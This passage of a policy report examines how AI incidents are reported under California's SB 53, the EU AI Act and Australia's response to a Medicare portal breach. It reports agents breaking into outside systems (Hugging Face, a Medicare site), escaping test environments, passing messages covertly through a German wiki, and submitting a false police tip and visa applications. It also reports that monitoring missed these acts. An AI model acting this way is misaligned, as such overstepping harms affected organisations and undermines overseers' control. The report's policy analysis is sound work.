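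Missing one such warning could be far worse than having to read several hundred minor reports, which favours a lower threshold. But the recipient also has to sort the reports well. The FAA's reviewers sorted reports of incidents near Reagan National Airport badly because they looked mainly for broken rules. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if it sorted incidents only by the damage done, because an agent that reaches an outside system and does nothing there may reveal as much about the developer's controls as one that steals data.

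*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, identifies the triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also urges the state to ensure that it gets enough information on serious incidents. California could do both with graded deadlines like the NRC's. A developer could send a short notice within two or three days if an agent reached a system outside the company or deceived the people monitoring it, and list contained escapes in a periodic report. The Hugging Face attack, the German incident and the visa applications would all have required a prompt notice. Analysts could look for patterns in the contained escapes without treating each one as an emergency.

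Lowering the harm threshold would still leave out models below the computing threshold. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider this more worrying than the Hugging Face breach and argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. The developer of an open model may never learn what someone does with a downloaded copy, so a reporting duty on developers would miss many of these incidents even if it covered every model.

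Reports from victims and other outsiders could fill part of that gap. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but Cal OES can choose whether to review their reports, while it must review those from frontier developers. Hugging Face knew about the July attack before OpenAI did, but Cal OES presumably would not have had to review a report from Hugging Face.

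## The EU AI Act: duties to report and powers to request

OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, although California's law did not require a report. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and allows the European Commission to demand documents from them or test the models itself. In July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

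### Two duties to report

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*), a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. In both cases the holder is the "provider", the company that develops the model or system and puts it on the market.

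| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Recipient | The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities where appropriate | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened |
| Content | Relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures | A report that may be incomplete at first |
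| Clock | "Without undue delay" | As soon as the provider establishes a likely causal link, and at most 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

The wording of Article 55 comes from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the Act's definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

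- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is lower than California's in some respects. For example, serious property damage can count even if it is below $1 billion. But the definition still requires harm, so it excludes near misses. DLA Piper says that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised them for this.

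The duty in Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period, so WSGR Data Advisor (2026) advises companies to check which of their models the AI Office can already supervise.

It is less clear whether Article 73 already applies. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, these will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) read Article 73 itself as having applied since August 2026, with only the requirements postponed. If they are right, providers must already report incidents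 but do not yet have to keep the logs that would help to explain them. The Omnibus also requires a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model to report incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

"Without undue delay" does not specify a number of days, but the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days. Companies can sign the code voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

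| Harm that the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and it applies even if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Like the NRC's rules for nuclear plants, the code lets a company report before it has finished investigating.

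The code lists a cybersecurity breach separately, but the Act's definition does not mention one. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a company that had not signed the code could argue that it did not have to report a break-in that caused no serious damage to property.

### What OpenAI reported

Commission officials told reporters on 31 July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, a day after tracing the attack to its own agents. If the officials were right, OpenAI notified the Commission by 21 July, well within five days.

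The officials did not name the provision, but of the two duties, only Article 55 fits, because Article 73 concerns high-risk systems and did not yet apply in July. OpenAI may also have sent the notice as a precaution, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act required it.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, concluded that this exemption probably put the breach outside the reporting rules. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents might not be. A Commission official also said the Act could apply if a model broke out of a test environment and affected the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert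 Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which summarised a Euronews report.

The facts do not settle the dispute, because several models took part. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it had never released. But DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, pointed out that another of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. Under Küsters's reading, the duty would cover an agent that attacked a company while a customer was using it, but not the same agent if it attacked during a test, even though the company would suffer the same harm.

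OpenAI's other incidents show how much depends on the developer's own judgement.

| Incident | Who found it | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Yes |
| Hijacking of a German wiki, spring 2026 | Outside researchers | Accounts differ |
| Activity on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, May 2026 | Outside researchers | No formal report by 18 September |

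OpenAI's agents made roughly 18,000 posts over two months on a disused German wiki for programmers, using them to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, had confirmed receiving a report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Bénin Web TV's *L’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* dates his statement to 7 September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, instead states that OpenAI did not report the incident. Both accounts could be right if the document OpenAI sent was not a formal incident report, but neither outlet offers this explanation.

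The Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said that it could not confirm this, and that the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The definition allows this reading, since nobody has shown that either incident caused serious harm. In November, Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

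### The power to request information

Under Article 91, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and any other information needed to check that it complies with the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the procedure. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it needs, set a deadline and warn of the fines for supplying incorrect information. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a structured discussion with the provider.

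Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

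Before August 2026 the Commission depended on companies to offer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, but those talks had not led to an offer of access, and a Commission spokesperson would not say whether it had asked for one.

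A company that ignores a request, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or refuses access for an evaluation can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If the Commission detected only one false answer in ten, the expected fine for giving one could still reach €60 million, far more than for an unreported incident in California.

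These are maximum fines, and the Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission also needs staff to check the answers, and the unit that received the new powers had 36 people at the start of August, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests within a month of receiving these powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents AI providers before the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

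Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked about the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations, and how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. It did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. In the other, the Commission asked more than 30 companies for the required summaries of their training data and for details of how they complied with copyright law. These companies had neither published the summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

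It is unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and EU procedure distinguishes simple requests from those made by formal decision. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the same applies to requests about models, a company could conceal a problem by not answering, but its silence would give the AI Office a reason to issue a formal decision.

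On 14 October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring as the topics. These match the topics of the August requests, so Euronews may have been describing the same letters.

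Little is known about the replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. That number may instead refer to the copyright requests, as it does in Mondaq's more detailed account. By mid-October the Commission had not announced any breach of the Act or any penalty.

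### What each tool can find

| Information | Duty to report | Power to request or evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident known only to the developer | The developer must send it | Only if a question happens to cover it |
| An escape that harmed nobody | Probably not reportable | Available if the AI Office asks about escapes |
| Security and monitoring before an incident | Not reportable | Available at any time |
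| Behaviour that the developer has not noticed | Not reported | Missing from the documents, but an evaluation might reveal it |

The duty to report is most useful for events that the AI Office has no reason to suspect, while requests are more useful once it knows what kind of event to look for. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, it could ask every large developer to list cases in which agents had reached outside systems without permission. The California attorney general's complaint suggests that such a request can produce new information, since it cites incidents that OpenAI reported to his office but had not made public.

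Neither tool would have revealed the wiki while OpenAI was unaware of it. The AI Office has therefore opened other channels, including a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for companies that build on someone else's model to report problems. Article 89 also gives those companies the right to complain about the model's provider. The researchers who found the wiki were not customers or employees of OpenAI, so a general channel for outsiders would also matter.

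### Protection, agent data and under-reporting

A developer that reports an incident may be giving a regulator evidence against itself. The Commission has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, but that statement does not stop anyone from using the facts in the report. EU aviation law gives much stronger protection because it prevents reports from being used for most punishment.

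That separation would need changes to work under the AI Act. Aviation law mainly protects individuals, whereas the AI Act places the duty on companies. A company that could avoid any fine by reporting would have less reason to prevent incidents. A narrower rule could protect employees who report internally, and could bar the Commission from basing a fine on a promptly filed report unless the company had been reckless. The Commission could still penalise late or misleading reports. Such a rule would not by itself protect a company from lawsuits by victims of the incident, which may worry developers more than fines.

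Other proposals concern the content of reports. Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts what a report should contain when someone attacks an AI agent. An ordinary AI failure may come down to one input and one output, but an agent's failure can develop over many steps. They suggest recording:

- which tools the agent used, and which systems it could reach
- what it read from and wrote to its memory
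- how much autonomy it had, and how much it could have had
- which tasks it passed to other agents, and the messages they exchanged.

They note that the same description could also be used for incidents that agents cause, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Act's logging rules do not specify these items. The rules require companies to keep logs for at least six months, a minimum that may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually.

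Several agents can also cause an incident together. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) for assuming that one system causes each incident. Their example was pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and pushed up prices without any agreement. A reporting form with space for only one agent would also have left out how the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated.

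Companies may object that such detailed reports would expose trade secrets. An agent's logs can reveal how a product works and may contain customers' personal data. The Act already requires authorities to keep trade secrets confidential, but the experts also worried about leaks and attacks on the reporting system. A database of recent security failures would be useful to hackers. Companies could send a short description first and keep the full logs, which the AI Office can request under Article 91. This would work only if companies had to preserve the logs from the day they discovered the incident.

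More detailed forms could also discourage companies from reporting, and a low number of reports is hard to interpret. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a count of incidents depends on how often systems fail, how widely people use them and how many failures people report. They compared press-based records of self-driving car incidents with the collision reports that California requires from every company testing such cars on public roads. California also records the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a rate. The press-based database had 75 incidents over more than ten years, and none in 57% of the months.

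The AI Office would need a similar measure of use to judge whether a developer's record is good or just incomplete. Anthropic supplied one when it searched its past tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000 runs. An incident form could include the number of comparable runs as well as a description of the one that went wrong.

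## The Medicare portal breach and late notice to those affected

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems in July, but Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare site, learned of the breach only when OpenAI told it, almost 12 weeks later.

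The fullest record of what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, built a timeline from them.

### From the breach to the prime minister's office

OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes the company's statement at length. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data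 from the Medicare site. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

| Date in 2026 (eastern Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 04:00 to 05:00 | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Staff find the email |
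| 14 September | The agency starts checking whether the security flaw is real |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber intelligence agency, and takes the portal offline |
| 16 September | ASD contacts OpenAI |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach |

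These dates follow the tabled documents as Information Age reports them, but some press reports differ. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) puts the breach on 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when the agent got in. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, but the documents record several discussions between the two on 19 September. The later date may refer to a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, which ASD had helped schedule for the 22nd.

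The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to detect it and another 29 to tell Services Australia, and the government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI began searching its earlier training and evaluation runs for other organisations that its agents had affected, and this search uncovered the Medicare portal breach. The search started at least three weeks after the breach. It covered billions of runs, which may explain some of the remaining delay. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. If the company is right, a similar breach today would be discovered within hours or days.

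### Why OpenAI waited 29 days

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny reports that the company had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after its investigation, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

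OpenAI's notice was inaccurate even after a month of checking. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but in its public statement of 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. By then, officials had passed the original assurance on to the minister in a submission dated 18 September. A short notice in August that marked which points were unconfirmed would have given the agency the same facts earlier and warned it not to rely on those points.

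The wait also left the flaw open to anyone else who found it. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. Services Australia took it down five days after the email arrived. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, the agency, acting at the same speed, could have taken the portal down by 17 August.

OpenAI had other opportunities to mention the breach. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and said afterwards that Altman had not raised it, according to Bot Mutiny. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then. In the United States, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that, according to Ryan, the company had refused to answer. By then, OpenAI had known about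 the Medicare breach for almost four weeks. The question was specific and relevant, but OpenAI could decline to answer because a letter from two legislators does not have the force of a subpoena.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI apologized at the start of *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), conceding that it "should have handled our response better".

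Parliament's committee on artificial intelligence wanted to question Altman, who declined and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's summary of the Guardian's report, he also said that OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly. OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

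Kwon's account fits the evidence better than the idea that OpenAI meant to hide the breach, since the company reported it without being asked and offered to brief the agency's security staff. But OpenAI had good reason to know that governments were closely interested in its agents' escapes, because California officials had discussed the Hugging Face attack at a public hearing two days before the company recorded the Medicare breach.

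### What a deadline would have required

If a law had required OpenAI to notify Services Australia within a fixed time of discovering the breach, the deadline, counted from 12 August, would have been 15 August under a 72-hour limit like New York's, or 27 August under a 15-day limit like California's. The email of 10 September would have missed the first by 26 days and the second by 14. Both deadlines could have fallen earlier, because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August.

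Australia had no law requiring AI developers to report incidents of this kind, and Fortune reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose them either. The US state laws would not have helped Services Australia in any case, because the reports they require go to state officials.

Australia's data-breach rules did not require OpenAI to notify anyone. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach of personal information it holds is likely to cause serious harm. Services Australia, not OpenAI, would have held that information, and OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information. The submission to the minister therefore stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. The Act also gives organisations 30 days to assess a suspected breach, so a developer under a similar rule could have taken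 29 days to check and still met the deadline.

A deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened the first 54 days, the longest part of the delay, and one that runs from the event would have expired before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. To shorten the time before discovery, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run or to search the records of finished runs at set intervals.

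### Delays inside the Australian government

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security problems. The choice had some merit, because the mailbox belonged to the agency's cybersecurity team, which could fix the flaw, and a security researcher who found the same weakness would have used it. But unlike an outside researcher, OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent, and it could also have telephoned the agency, its minister or ASD.

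The mailbox was also slow. Agency staff checked it in a "daily sweep", according to the documents, yet they found the email only after 35 and a half hours. A check every 24 hours should have found it by the early morning of 11 September, so either Thursday's sweep did not happen or the person doing it missed the message. The first call from Three Mile Island to the NRC was similarly delayed when it reached an answering service. Services Australia has a 24-hour security operations centre, but the email did not go there first.

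Staff opened the email on Friday afternoon and began to assess it. The next recorded step was a check on Monday that the flaw was real. That day Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". On Tuesday the agency's penetration testers, who try to break into systems to find weaknesses, helped it confirm the flaw. The agency escalated the incident but rated its impact as low.

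No one told ASD until 17:26 on 15 September. Like OpenAI, but on a smaller scale, the agency had chosen to check the facts before telling another body that could have helped to check them. ASD contacted OpenAI the next day.

Other bodies waited longer to be told. On Saturday 19 September, someone from Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched early that year to deal with this technology. He replied that it had not, because it had first focused on verifying the problem, containing it and looking for further damage. The staffer suggested briefing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

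The nine-day delay was less serious than it looks in one respect, because the prime minister's office could not have repaired the portal, which had already been offline for four days when the office heard. The late notice to the national coordinator may have mattered more, because OpenAI's review had also identified activity on the websites of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If the coordinator had known on 11 September, they could have asked other agencies to search their logs that weekend.

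The minister's staff were also worried about publicity. On 18 September they read that OpenAI had begun to publish reports of its agents' misbehaviour, and asked whether the Medicare breach would be next. McDonald wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. This was defensible while his team was still reading the logs to establish what the agent had done. But it also meant that his organisation, which had itself just been notified late, was trying to control when the public found out.

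### OpenAI's disclosure timetable

The reports that worried the minister's staff came from a new OpenAI scheme. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September along with six reports, describes how the company will investigate and disclose cases in which a model's behaviour departs from its instructions, goals or safety limits. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report.

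Any OpenAI employee can flag a case of unexpected model behaviour. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the framework's three tracks.

| Track | Target for the public report | The same target counted from 12 August |
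|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days | 20 August |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days | 28 August |
| Larger investigation, including cases that may require notice to third parties | None | None |

The last column is hypothetical, since the framework did not exist in August. Either target would have fallen at least 13 days before the email to Services Australia. But a break-in at a government website that took a month to investigate would most likely go on the slow track, for which OpenAI has set no target. The timetable is therefore firmest for cases that concern nobody outside the company, such as a model that conceals its own mistakes in a summary.

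The targets also apply only to publication, not to notifying those affected. An affected organisation needs a private warning first, because a public report could draw attention to a flaw it has not yet fixed. Kwon's promise at the hearing to notify affected parties immediately covers this, although he did not specify a number of hours or days. OpenAI can change both the targets and the promise at any time. Any target would have to run from the date OpenAI first flagged a case, which nobody outside the company can determine.

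### Anthropic's false tip and visa applications

Anthropic faced a similar problem that autumn. At 23:27 on 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police web form for tips about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

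The website's filter marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. It stopped the tests and told the police on 7 October, and met them the next day. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

Anthropic also discovered in late September that its models had sent the 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The accounts agree that one application dates from May 2026 but differ on the other 19. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), on an opinion site, cites a department official who dates them to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's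 *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026. If the official's date is right, those 19 went unnoticed for more than a year.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Occurred | 19 June 2026 | 18 July 2026 | 19 in August 2025 or August 2026, one in May 2026 |
| Detected | By 12 August | 28 September | Late September 2026 |
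| Affected body told | 10 September | 7 October | 8 October |
| Days to detection | 54 | 72 | Over a year for most of them, or one to two months |
| Days from detection to notice | 29 | 9 | Roughly one to two weeks |

Once Anthropic knew of the tip, it gave notice in nine days, about three times as fast as OpenAI. That would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one by six days. However, Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to discover what had happened. Detection took 72 of the 81 days before the police heard, and so accounted for almost all of the two-month delay they complained about.

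The order in which Anthropic searched its records partly explains the late notice. In July it began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, in which models attack practice systems and are supposed to have no internet access. It then extended the search to tests where it had deliberately given models internet access, looking first for serious incidents and later for minor ones. Starting with the most dangerous tests was sensible, but it meant that people affected by lesser incidents heard last.

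Anthropic described the impact of these cases as minimal, and compared with the Medicare breach it was. No computer system was at risk in Philadelphia, but a false witness can send detectives after the wrong person. If the spam filter had let the tip through, the police would have had 81 days to act on it. Anthropic deserves no credit for the filter, and a law whose threshold depends on the harm done would have treated the tip as trivial with or without it. A one-line message in July telling the police to ignore the tip would have helped them more than the full report in October.

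Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. OpenAI has also blocked live access in the research environments where the Medicare breach began, and its models there now browse stored copies of web pages. These restrictions should prevent many incidents of this kind and so reduce the need for notices. But the companies can lift them whenever they choose, unless a government makes them compulsory.

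### Australia's planned legislation

The Australian government set up a taskforce to investigate the breach, review cyber incidents involving AI and consider whether anyone had committed an offence. The taskforce will also examine whether Australia's law against breaking into computer systems, which was written with human intruders in mind, suits AI agents. Information Age reports that the government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

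Little is public about what the legislation will contain. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, a Vietnamese report based on other outlets, describes two ideas under consideration: criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain violations, and a specialised AI safety body. It also lists unsettled questions, including how to define negligence and how to enforce the law against a company based abroad. Critics of the present rules want compulsory notification of breaches and larger fines, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*.

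Criminal liability and compulsory notification could work against each other. OpenAI's email of 10 September was also evidence that its model had entered a government computer without permission. A company that expects to be prosecuted for what it reports has a reason to investigate for as long as it can and write as little as possible. A safe harbour for prompt reports would weaken this incentive. If OpenAI had faced the threat of prosecution but no penalty for silence, it could have been less willing to send the email at all, since Services Australia had no other way of learning about the breach.

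At the hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of breaches, in Australia and elsewhere. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that the company is also setting up a task force, with independent Australian members, to recommend policies on notification and coordination with government. OpenAI's staff know best how long it takes to trace an agent's actions through billions of runs, but they also have an interest in a long deadline, so the government will need its own estimate of how soon a developer can send a first notice.

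The legislation will have to settle who receives that notice. In September, OpenAI told only the agency, and the AI Safety Institute found out nine days later. A rule that named only a new safety body would create the opposite problem, because the agency whose website is open to attack needs to be told at the same time.

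## Evaluation results and near misses in AI development

OpenAI's email to Services Australia concerned a break-in that had already happened. Developers also learn of dangers that have not yet harmed anyone, from test results and from agents that escape a test without doing damage. Incident laws mostly don't cover this information, because they apply only when there is harm. Other laws and agreements cover some of it, and under them developers share anything from a short summary to access to the model itself.

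### Routes for evaluation data

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes between formal notices to a government body about qualifying events and the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Evaluation data do not fit neatly into either category because some laws require them on a schedule, even when no event has occurred.

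| Route | Type of sharing | Recipient | When | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report under California's SB 53 | Mandatory | The public | By the release of a new model | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments, in California and, from 2027, New York | Mandatory | Cal OES; the office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | A summary |
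| Technical documentation under the EU AI Act | On request | The AI Office | When the office asks | Evaluation results and methods |
| Model report under the EU's Code of Practice | Required of companies that signed the code | The AI Office | By the release of the model | Results, reasoning and sample transcripts |
| Testing agreement | Voluntary | The US or UK government institute | Usually before release | Access to the model |
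| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Independent evaluators | Continuously | Whatever access the company agrees to |

California's transparency report has the widest audience but gives little detail. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish the report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified version. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe in general terms what it removed and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could still ask for it.

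A developer does not have to issue a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, and the agent that broke into the Medicare site ran on such a model. The periodic summaries fill part of this gap. Cal OES quotes the clause that requires a large developer to send it "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty.

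The word "any" limits the duty, since a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. SB 53 does require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. But each developer writes its own framework, so it largely decides how often and how thoroughly to assess its models. An official who reads the summary learns the developer's conclusion but not what the model did in the tests.

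The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results, but they have to share it only when the AI Office asks. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must also send the AI Office a model report, without being asked, when they release a model with systemic risk. The report contains the model's evaluation results and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company must update it if something materially undermines those reasons.

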